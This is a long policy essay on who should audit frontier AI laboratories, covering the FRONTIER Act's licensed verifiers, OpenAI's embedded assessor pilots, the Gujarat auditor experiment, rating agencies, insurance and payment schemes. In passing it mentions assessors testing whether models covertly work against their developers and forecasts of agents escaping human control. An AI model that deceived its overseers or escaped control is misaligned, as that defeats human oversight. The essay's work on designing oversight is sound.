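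Fathom (2026), the nonprofit run by Freedman that developed the verifier model, argues that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes can keep pace with AI better than fixed rules can. Competing methods are an advantage when nobody knows which is best. Accountability for outcomes is harder to achieve, because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier overlooks a danger that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. The threat of revocation would deter that verifier only if someone checked its work before a disaster. The bill permits such checks, since the Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding.

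The threat of a lawsuit would add little to a verifier's incentive to be careful. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by the models they assess, unless the victim shows by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Shavell's work on injurers with limited assets suggests that this immunity weakens deterrence less than it seems to. A verifier with $50m could never pay for a $10tn epidemic, and without protection many capable firms might refuse the work. Immunity is harder to justify for a disaster that costs $1bn, the lowest property loss that the bill counts as catastrophic, because an insurer could cover much of that.

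### Who hires the verifier and what it can see

The laboratory must hire the verifier within a year after the government first licenses one that can take clients, or within 90 days after the laboratory enters the top category, whichever is later. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment. If the first licence came on that day and everyone used the full time allowed, the first six-monthly report would arrive about two years after the bill became law.

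The verifier has much stronger rights than an invited assessor. The laboratory must promptly give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. It can impose security rules, but these must be narrowly tailored. Refusing access can cost the laboratory up to $1m a day. The government's power to obtain a court injunction matters more, because even a year of refusal would cost at most $365m, far less than the illustrative $20bn gain from an early release.

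Each report goes to the laboratory and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the laboratory can't negotiate over the findings before the regulator sees them. The laboratory then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security details, among other things, and the Under Secretary can review a redaction that seems too broad. The regulator can demand the full report, but the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request.

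The bill's verification rules don't restrict when a laboratory may dismiss one licensed verifier and hire another. Officials could add such a restriction to the conflict-of-interest rules. Without one, a verifier with full access to the laboratory would also have a strong reason not to displease it.

### A test that needs a probability

The bill defines acceptable mitigation through a comparison of benefits and risks. Mitigation is good enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* its harm, a model passes when

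*B* > *pH*.

This is society's side of the release decision worked out earlier. A verifier needs at least a rough idea of *p* to apply it, but the bill does not require anyone to write *p* down. A six-monthly report must describe methods, weaknesses and remedies, but it can call mitigation adequate without giving any probability. Two verifiers whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could reach the same verdict, and nobody could later work out which had forecast better.

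The result depends heavily on numbers that the bill leaves open. Assume the illustrative benefit of $900bn and a value of $10m per life. A model that might cause an attack with 1 million deaths would then pass if the probability of the attack were below 9%. For extinction, at $1m per life, the limit would be the 0.011% calculated earlier. A verifier's choice of which catastrophe to consider can therefore change the acceptable probability by a factor of 800.

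The definition has another weakness that better forecasts would not fix. Suppose a model has the same $900bn benefit and a 5% chance of causing the $10tn attack. The expected harm is $500bn, so the model passes. A $1bn safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250bn of expected harm, but on a literal reading the mitigation is already acceptable without it. Shavell separates the decision to do something dangerous from the decision about how much care to take, and the bill's test covers only the first. A better test would also require any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

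Forecasts could still enter this system without a new statute. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could require every report to state probabilities over Abaluck's horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The verifier could also propose AI evaluators in its plan. With reports every six months, a one-month forecast would expire five months before the next report, so the requirement would have to include more frequent updates.

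### From a bad report to an order

After a critical report, the laboratory has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier still can't do this itself, but the change fills the gap that Transformer identified in the earlier draft.

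Whether a forecast could justify such an order depends on the meaning of "imminent". Fathom wants the government to have more tools for closing safety gaps early, and reads the bill as reserving the strongest action until a catastrophe is imminent. But the text may allow earlier action, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic *risk*, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A 3% chance of an epidemic within a year is arguably a present risk, even if the epidemic itself would be months away. A laboratory would dispute that reading in court, and Congress could avoid the dispute by stating a probability in the bill.

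One provision could help forecasters because it requires officials to apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published before making a finding. Once the department had published a forecasting method, it could not issue an order in that area without running the forecast. The order would still depend on the Secretary's judgement, so the provision would not create the automatic trigger that Abaluck wants.

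### The bill's prospects and the states

By mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the parts of his AI package in time for a floor vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates support outside auditing. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced, and the Democrats who then take over may prefer a different text.

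Trahan's office told reporters that the federal package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's new law on standards for verifiers, which Jefferson Public Radio reported in September, might therefore not operate independently for long. States would keep some role under the FRONTIER Act. A state attorney general who opts in receives verifiers' reports and can sue for penalties, although the state's case pauses if the federal attorney general brings one over the same violations.

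Someone founding a verifier now should plan for either state or federal rules. Its methods, security and staff would be useful under both, but a business that depended on one state's licence could lose its market if Congress overrode that state's law.

### OpenAI's four invited assessors

Laboratories have meanwhile started to admit assessors without waiting for a law. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and the agreements it announced on 16 November go further by letting some of them examine training as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose work differs considerably:

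| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Covers one run; narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
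| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of the details come from the assessors and commentators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit from early December, with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027.

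Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5bn, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a company would struggle to assess a potential buyer impartially, and a forecasting operator should not be for sale to the laboratories it forecasts.

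OpenAI's chief executive had pledged access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says it doesn't have that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

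Time is also short. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This should worry anyone who plans to use AI evaluators to read a laboratory's records, as Abaluck wants. AI evaluators might do better with months to prepare and people checking samples of their work, but the case suggests that they are poorly suited to a short visit.

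### Who controls what the assessors publish

The assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for redactions. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weakened its conclusions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. These rights are valuable because readers can better judge how much to trust a report when they know what is missing from it.

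Other terms leave OpenAI with considerable control. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm, but the records don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. This rule is reasonable because engineers can be mistaken. However, if an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee can't raise concerns about the company with Apollo privately.

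That restriction matters more because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this autumn for allegedly mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). Mowshowitz writes that all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and that their dismissal, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to outsiders.

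The ban on publishing results about internal models would particularly damage forecasts, because a laboratory would probably see the first signs of recursive self-improvement in a model it had not released. Transluce can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. That committee may well act on them, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment, not to a regulator.

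In September OpenAI had also set out seven principles for outside assessors. One gives a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers, but it could make forecasts useless. If a laboratory had 30 days to respond, a 30-day forecast would expire on the day the public saw it. An operator should send forecasts to the regulator immediately, even if the public has to wait.

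### Promises under the White House Accord

ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed, in the White House Accord, to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported in September that the accord, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump, also covers an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could dismiss an inconvenient auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise.

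The current assessments would not fully meet a promise to have controls audited. METR and Transluce examine some controls, such as monitoring systems and tests, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An external auditor would have to check this, and would need access to managers' decisions as well as models.

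As described, Anthropic's plan to give a METR team employee-like access goes further than OpenAI's pilots. Like the pilots, though, it is voluntary, and no law requires Anthropic to continue it.

### Why invitation and triggers don't mix

If an invited assessor started issuing forecasts that could stop a laboratory's work, the laboratory would have a strong reason to withhold records, narrow the next agreement or let the current one lapse. The assessor could raise its forecast whenever the laboratory withheld something, but that would create a different problem.

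Buck describes the dilemma for risk ratings in general. An assessor that gives secretive companies bad scores encourages them to disclose more, but its scores are no longer its honest best guess. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little about it, some staff at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible. But ignoring the secrecy rewards a company for hiding bad news.

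A forecaster whose estimates can stop a laboratory's work should not inflate them because the laboratory withholds information. Suppose the honest estimate is 1%, work must stop at 3%, and the evaluator reports 5% because the laboratory has locked some files. Work stops at a laboratory that the evaluator doesn't believe is dangerous, and the evaluator's record of accuracy suffers. The solution is to report 1%, say how uncertain it is, and punish the refusal separately. An invited assessor has no penalty to impose, but a contractor or verifier backed by statute does, so it doesn't need to distort the forecast.

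A trigger also requires figures that are comparable across laboratories, so that laboratories posing the same danger receive the same order. Buck's classification lists METR's pilot report on four companies as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. He thinks comparability puts pressure on companies but makes them less willing to share information. METR's choice was probably right for a voluntary exercise, but a regulator's figures should be comparable.

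### Matching the operator to the forecast

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to choose. It covers four possible developers of tests for AI models: governments, contractors working with governments, third parties funded by government grants, and AI companies. It proposes nine criteria, applied in two steps, for finding developers that are both capable and suitable. The main concerns are conflicts of interest, the information and skills the work requires, and the blurred boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it. The paper is about tests, but all three concerns also apply to forecasting.

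No single operator has the best information for every forecast. A forecast of agents escaping human control depends mainly on the laboratory's records, so any operator with full access could make it. Biological forecasts also need government intelligence, so they could go to a contractor with security clearance if an agency doesn't make them. Forecasting release dates is simple enough for a grant-funded nonprofit that wants to build a track record.

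Conflicts of interest narrow the list of candidates further. They count against the laboratory, and also against a verifier or a government contractor, each of which gains from keeping its client.

Developing an AI forecaster is almost inseparable from running it, because whoever writes its instructions also shapes its answers. Suppose the records contain evidence that doubles the odds of a disaster. A forecaster told to start from 0.1% will report about 0.2%, while one told to start from 1% will report about 2%. If work must stop when the forecast reaches 1.5%, the choice of starting figure determines whether it stops. A government that has a nonprofit build the forecasters and a contractor run them should therefore apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to both.

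For a scheme with a trigger, a government contractor is the strongest private option, provided that a statute gives it access and the government owns the evaluators. The laboratory doesn't choose the contractor, and the contractor can hire people whom an agency can't. Licensed verifiers come next, and the FRONTIER Act's access and reporting rules would be worth copying even if the laboratory didn't choose the verifier. Invited assessors are better for developing methods, and they can start now. This ranking depends on how much more lenient verifiers are when the laboratory chooses them, and on whether a government client puts similar pressure on its contractor.

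| Operator | Who pays | Who selects | Access | Power to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Itself | Itself | Complete | Its own decision | Profits from overlooking a dangerous release |
| Government agency | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | Lawmakers and ministers | Whatever the statute grants | The agency, within secrecy laws | Political pressure and scarce specialists |
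| Government contractor | Government | Government | Whatever the statute lets the government share | Set by the contract | The client can let an unwelcome forecaster's contract lapse |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Laboratory, as the client | Laboratory, from licensed bodies | All that is reasonably necessary, by law | Laboratory publishes a redacted copy; regulator can see everything | The laboratory can look for a gentler verifier |
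| Invited assessor (OpenAI's pilots) | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Laboratory, which may also approve staff | Whatever the laboratory agrees to | Assessor, subject to redactions and bans | The laboratory can narrow the access or decline to renew it |

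## Deciding who selects and pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would choose and pay the operator that writes the AI evaluator's instructions. The operator has income to protect, even though the AI evaluator does not. Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have long chosen and paid their own assessors, so there is evidence on how much leniency this arrangement produces.

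### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

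The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old rules continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
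4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, while the re-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The plants responded by reducing pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%.

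In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the result.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each supports the others. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor extra for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, and if the fee were too low, even an assigned auditor would skip measurements. The old system licensed auditors, threatened to remove their licences and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant. Those safeguards failed while plants chose and paid their auditors, which is a warning for any scheme of licensed verifiers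 that relies on similar safeguards.

### What carries over to a few laboratories

The fixed fee and the central pool should work as well for five laboratories as for 473 plants. Random assignment is practical too. According to J-PAL, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors across the state since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials decide who audits whom. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for random assignment.

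Re-checks are much harder to apply to forecasts. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions soon after the first, but nobody can measure the true probability of an epidemic to check a 1% forecast. A second operator can only read the same records and make its own forecast. If both operators make the same mistake, the re-check will miss it. And if the regulator punishes operators for disagreeing with the re-check, they will try to guess the second forecast.

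A regulator could get round this by planting evidence. In a report for the experiment's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent might be impractical for factories, because the regulator would have to encourage some of them to pollute more. Planting evidence would be easier with an evaluator that only reads files. The regulator could copy a laboratory's records, insert an invented test result showing that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and check that the forecast rises. The invented result would have to be realistic enough that neither the evaluator nor its operator recognised it as fake.

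Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so owners had reason to fear a bad report. A parallel trial, for which Duflo and colleagues give preliminary results, raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Officials issued more citations but imposed few extra costly penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. Accurate forecasts might likewise change little at a laboratory if nobody can act on them.

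The benefit would probably be smaller at AI laboratories, for two reasons. First, Duflo and colleagues suspect that misreporting was less severe at Gujarat's largest plants because their auditors cared more about their own reputations. A research nonprofit such as METR may resemble those auditors more than it does a firm selling audits for $480. Second, support for reform was unusually broad in Gujarat. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the study's influence partly to wide agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system wasn't working. Laboratories that choose their own assessors today may not see this as a problem.

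### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison in one respect, because they sell judgements about rare future events. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

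Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The comparison used the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise. S&P raised its ratings only for the issuers it had most reason to please, those whose bonds probably brought higher fees or who had more to gain from a better rating.

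The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, a much milder distortion than the false reports in Gujarat. The damage may have been limited because bond defaults eventually expose a careless rating agency. A careless catastrophe forecaster is less likely to be exposed this way.

The study also can show only that S&P's earlier ratings were lower, not that they were more accurate. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that the issuer-pays model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It found that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This is a good defence if investors mainly need to know which of two bonds is safer, but a trigger depends on the level of the forecast as well as the ranking. If every forecast is a third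 too low, the laboratories remain in the right order, but a trigger set at 3% won't operate until the real risk reaches 4.5%.

Having someone else pay doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A better rating lets some investors hold such bonds while setting aside less capital, so these customers wanted inflated ratings. A government that wants its national laboratories to win a race could put similar pressure on an operator it pays. The operator's income should therefore not depend on whether ministers like the forecasts.

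### Company audits after Enron

The United States tried supervising auditors without changing who hires them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, it also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, blame those fees for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud.

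In 2002 Congress placed the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Congress also restricted what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the securities regulator spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

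This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment or the bond study. Congress introduced the overseer and the restrictions on other services together, just after a scandal that had frightened auditors, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the overseer's effect. In principle, an overseer makes lenient auditors more likely to be caught but doesn't remove their reason to be lenient.

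*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. It also proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop laboratories from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between laboratories and auditors. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess laboratories. The paper still calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

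### Paying from a common pool

The most direct alternative is for all the laboratories to pay into one fund, which hires the operators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a company spending $19bn to $100bn would contribute $10m to $50m. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

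That is roughly enough money for a serious operation. Examining four threats at five laboratories could take up to 240 people, according to the staffing estimate for public auditors discussed earlier. If each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $120m a year, or $24m per laboratory. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings cost about $180 per plant, which was a fifth of the auditor's fee. Re-checks at the same proportion of the cost here would add $24m a year across the five laboratories.

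Capital spending alone is a poor basis for the charge, though, because a laboratory that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little of it. The charge should also be based on rent.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' own industry group, convene the first members and provide the initial money. That would be quick, but a laboratory could stop paying after a forecast it disliked. A statutory levy avoids this problem. Duflo and colleagues recommended that the regulator in Gujarat collect audit fees itself and treat non-payment as an offence. An AI levy should be set for several years at a time and go straight to the pool, because a legislature that votes on the money every year could cut it as easily as a laboratory could.

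### Choosing by lot for a fixed term

A central pool removes the laboratory's power over the operator's fee, but somebody still has to choose the operator. A regulator could match each laboratory with the operator that best understands its work, but it could also send the harshest operator to a laboratory that has quarrelled with the government. Assigning operators by lottery prevents that, and the regulator can still protect quality by deciding beforehand which operators are competent to enter.

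With only three operators, conflicts of interest could make the lottery meaningless. If one has a research contract with the laboratory and another has just hired the laboratory's former head of safety, only the third is eligible. A laboratory could even deliberately disqualify the operator it fears most by offering it a consulting contract. Operators in the pool should therefore accept no other work from any laboratory, a stricter rule than disclosure.

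Fixed terms address a different problem, the closeness that develops between assessors and clients. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. The study can't prove that the relationship caused the higher ratings, but the default rates make it hard to argue that these companies were safer.

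An operator takes months to learn how a laboratory keeps its records, and changing operators too often would waste that knowledge. Three-year terms that cannot be renewed at the same laboratory seem a reasonable compromise. The handover also provides a check. If the outgoing operator puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.5% and its successor reads the same records and says 3%, at least one of them should explain its estimate. But changing operators does little good if each still depends on the goodwill of its next client. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were false.

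### Putting an insurer's money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law and AI) proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that laboratories choose and pay. After a disaster, a lenient verifier may lose its reputation, but an insurer has to pay the claims, so the insurer has a reason to inspect the laboratory properly and charge more for dangerous work.

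An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no laboratory would fund alone. A blog post by LawAI, the same institute, compares this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from the work than the owner does. An insurer that covered all five laboratories would have a similar reason to support shared safety research.

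Insurance can do this only if laboratories would otherwise owe damages. Negligence law makes that uncertain, as discussed earlier, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that victims must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If courts would award no damages, the insurer would have no claims to pay, so compulsory insurance would need stricter liability alongside it.

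Insurers also have to be willing to offer cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are pulling back mainly because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the inspections that would have let insurers reduce the risk as well as price it. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. A laboratory's insurer could demand much better access, but it would then need its own evaluators, with the same problems of secrecy and skill.

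The most serious objection is that no insurer could pay for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer provides $50bn of cover, and a safeguard would cut the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%:

| Disaster | Value of the safeguard to society | Value to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn of damage | $250m | $250m |
| $10tn epidemic | $50bn | $250m |
| Extinction ($8,000tn) | $40tn | Nothing |

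The insurer has the right incentive for the $50bn disaster. For the epidemic, it has the problem Shavell described, because others bear any loss beyond its cover. It has no incentive for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The laboratory also usually chooses its insurer, so insurers would compete for its business. They would lose money if they were lenient about ordinary accidents, but not if they were lenient about extinction.

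Investors could provide more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The laboratory pays them regular interest. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Because the money is set aside, it can't disappear in a bankruptcy. The interest rate would also work as a second forecast. If a bond that lost its whole value in a disaster paid 3 percentage points more than a safe investment, its buyers would probably put the annual risk below 3%, since they also want compensation for taking the risk. But bondholders have no more reason than insurers to think about extinction, because their money would then be worthless whether or not they got it back.

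Shared liability is another way to cover losses too large for one company. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if laboratories had to help pay for one another's catastrophes, they might insure themselves jointly, as many of the largest US law firms do. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. The racing model is a reason for caution, because close monitoring could also show rivals how near they are to one another. A $10tn epidemic could also still bankrupt all the laboratories before they had paid for it.

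Compulsory insurance is therefore worth having for disasters that cost up to tens of billions of dollars, and an insurer that pays for such losses would be a useful critic of an operator's forecasts. But an insurer can't replace an operator for the risks that led Abaluck to propose his scheme.

### When leniency pays

For those risks, the operator has to lose something if it is lenient. Let *p* be the chance that somebody re-checks its work, *d* the chance that the re-check detects leniency, *V* the value of the contract to the operator, and *g* what it gains by being lenient. If detection always costs it the contract, leniency doesn't pay when

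*pdV* > *g*.

Suppose the contract is worth $30m in future profit, the regulator re-checks 20% of the work, and a re-check detects leniency half the time. The expected penalty for leniency is 0.2 × 0.5 × $30m, or $3m. If leniency saves the operator $2m by reducing its work and avoiding arguments with the laboratory, honesty is more profitable.

If the laboratory chooses the operator, and leniency raises the operator's chance of winning another $30m contract from 70% to 95%, the operator's expected gain from leniency rises by $7.5m to $9.5m. The same re-checks no longer deter it. Re-checking everything would, by raising the expected penalty to $15m, but assigning the operator by lot is much cheaper.

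Duflo and colleagues warn against re-checking just 2% of the work and making the penalty ten times larger, although this could work in theory. Fewer re-checks make it easier to bribe whoever does them and make each bribe worth more. The researchers' 20% re-check rate was a practical compromise, and it is a sensible starting point for an AI scheme.

Detecting leniency half the time may be optimistic, because two honest operators can easily disagree about a small probability. A long run of low forecasts is more informative than a single one, which proves nothing. If an operator makes 20 forecasts a month and a fifth of them are re-checked, there are 48 comparisons a year. An operator as honest as the re-checker should give the lower forecast in about 24 of them. If the forecasts were independent, it would give the lower one 36 or more times less than once in a thousand years. But many forecasts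 depend on the same records, so the regulator should treat such a result as a reason to investigate and not as proof of leniency.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator will dismiss a lenient operator. With 30 qualified firms, that is easy to believe. With three, dismissing one could leave a laboratory without forecasts for months while the other two hired staff and learned its systems. All three operators would know this. If *k* is the chance that the regulator really ends the contract after finding leniency, the condition becomes *pdkV* > *g*:

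| Arrangement | Share re-checked (*p*) | Chance of dismissal (*k*) | Expected penalty | Gain from leniency | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chooses among many operators | 20% | 100% | $3m | $9.5m | Yes |
| Lottery among many operators | 20% | 100% | $3m | $2m | No |
| Lottery among three operators | 20% | 10% | $0.3m | $2m | Yes |
| The same, with every forecast re-checked | 100% | 10% | $1.5m | $2m | Yes |
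| The same, with 20% re-checked and a $20m deposit | 20% | 10% | $2.3m | $2m | No |

If the regulator can never dismiss anyone, *k* is zero and no number of re-checks will deter leniency. The last row shows one solution, a deposit that the operator loses whenever the regulator establishes leniency, even if the operator keeps the contract. Few research nonprofits have $20m to spare, so the pool could hold back part of their fees until they had built up the deposit. Gujarat's accuracy pay was a milder version in which the least accurate auditors received a third less than the best but kept their work.

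A founder can also make the threat of dismissal more credible. Government ownership of the evaluators and past forecasts, recommended earlier, would help, and the pool could pay a fourth operator to keep trained staff ready. If these measures raised the chance of dismissal from 10% to 70%, the expected penalty would be $2.1m, just enough to make honesty the more profitable choice without a deposit.

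## Giving evaluators access and choosing the models they are built on

An operator with good incentives will still forecast badly if it reads the wrong records or uses an unsuitable model. Access comes first because the security rules limit which models the operator can use.

### What an evaluator has to read

Besides the code, training runs and research notes on Abaluck's list, an evaluator needs the laboratory's plans and budgets to forecast the effects of planned work. Brundage and colleagues add records of how the laboratory uses its computing power, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. An evaluator needs such broad access because a company might, as in one of their examples, protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. An evaluator that read only the safety tests would see effective safeguards and forecast low risk,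 although a thief with the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

Some evidence isn't in any file. Finding out the worst a model could do requires testing it with its safeguards switched off, and employees may know about a warning that managers never wrote down. The evaluator only reads files, so separate testers and interviewers have to gather this evidence and add it to them.

### Two sets of secrets

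Abaluck wants evaluators to run on isolated machines, which would keep a laboratory's secrets from the company that made the evaluator. But for Claude to read OpenAI's code on machines that Anthropic doesn't control, Anthropic would have to hand over Claude's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Abaluck doesn't explain why Anthropic would agree. A statute would probably have to make handing over the weights a condition of authorisation.

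A secure enclave, which is hardware that hides data and software even from whoever runs the machine, could protect both sides. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Until enclaves can hold a frontier model, an operator could copy a practice from company mergers. A "clean team" examines confidential material in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions in which it could be exploited.

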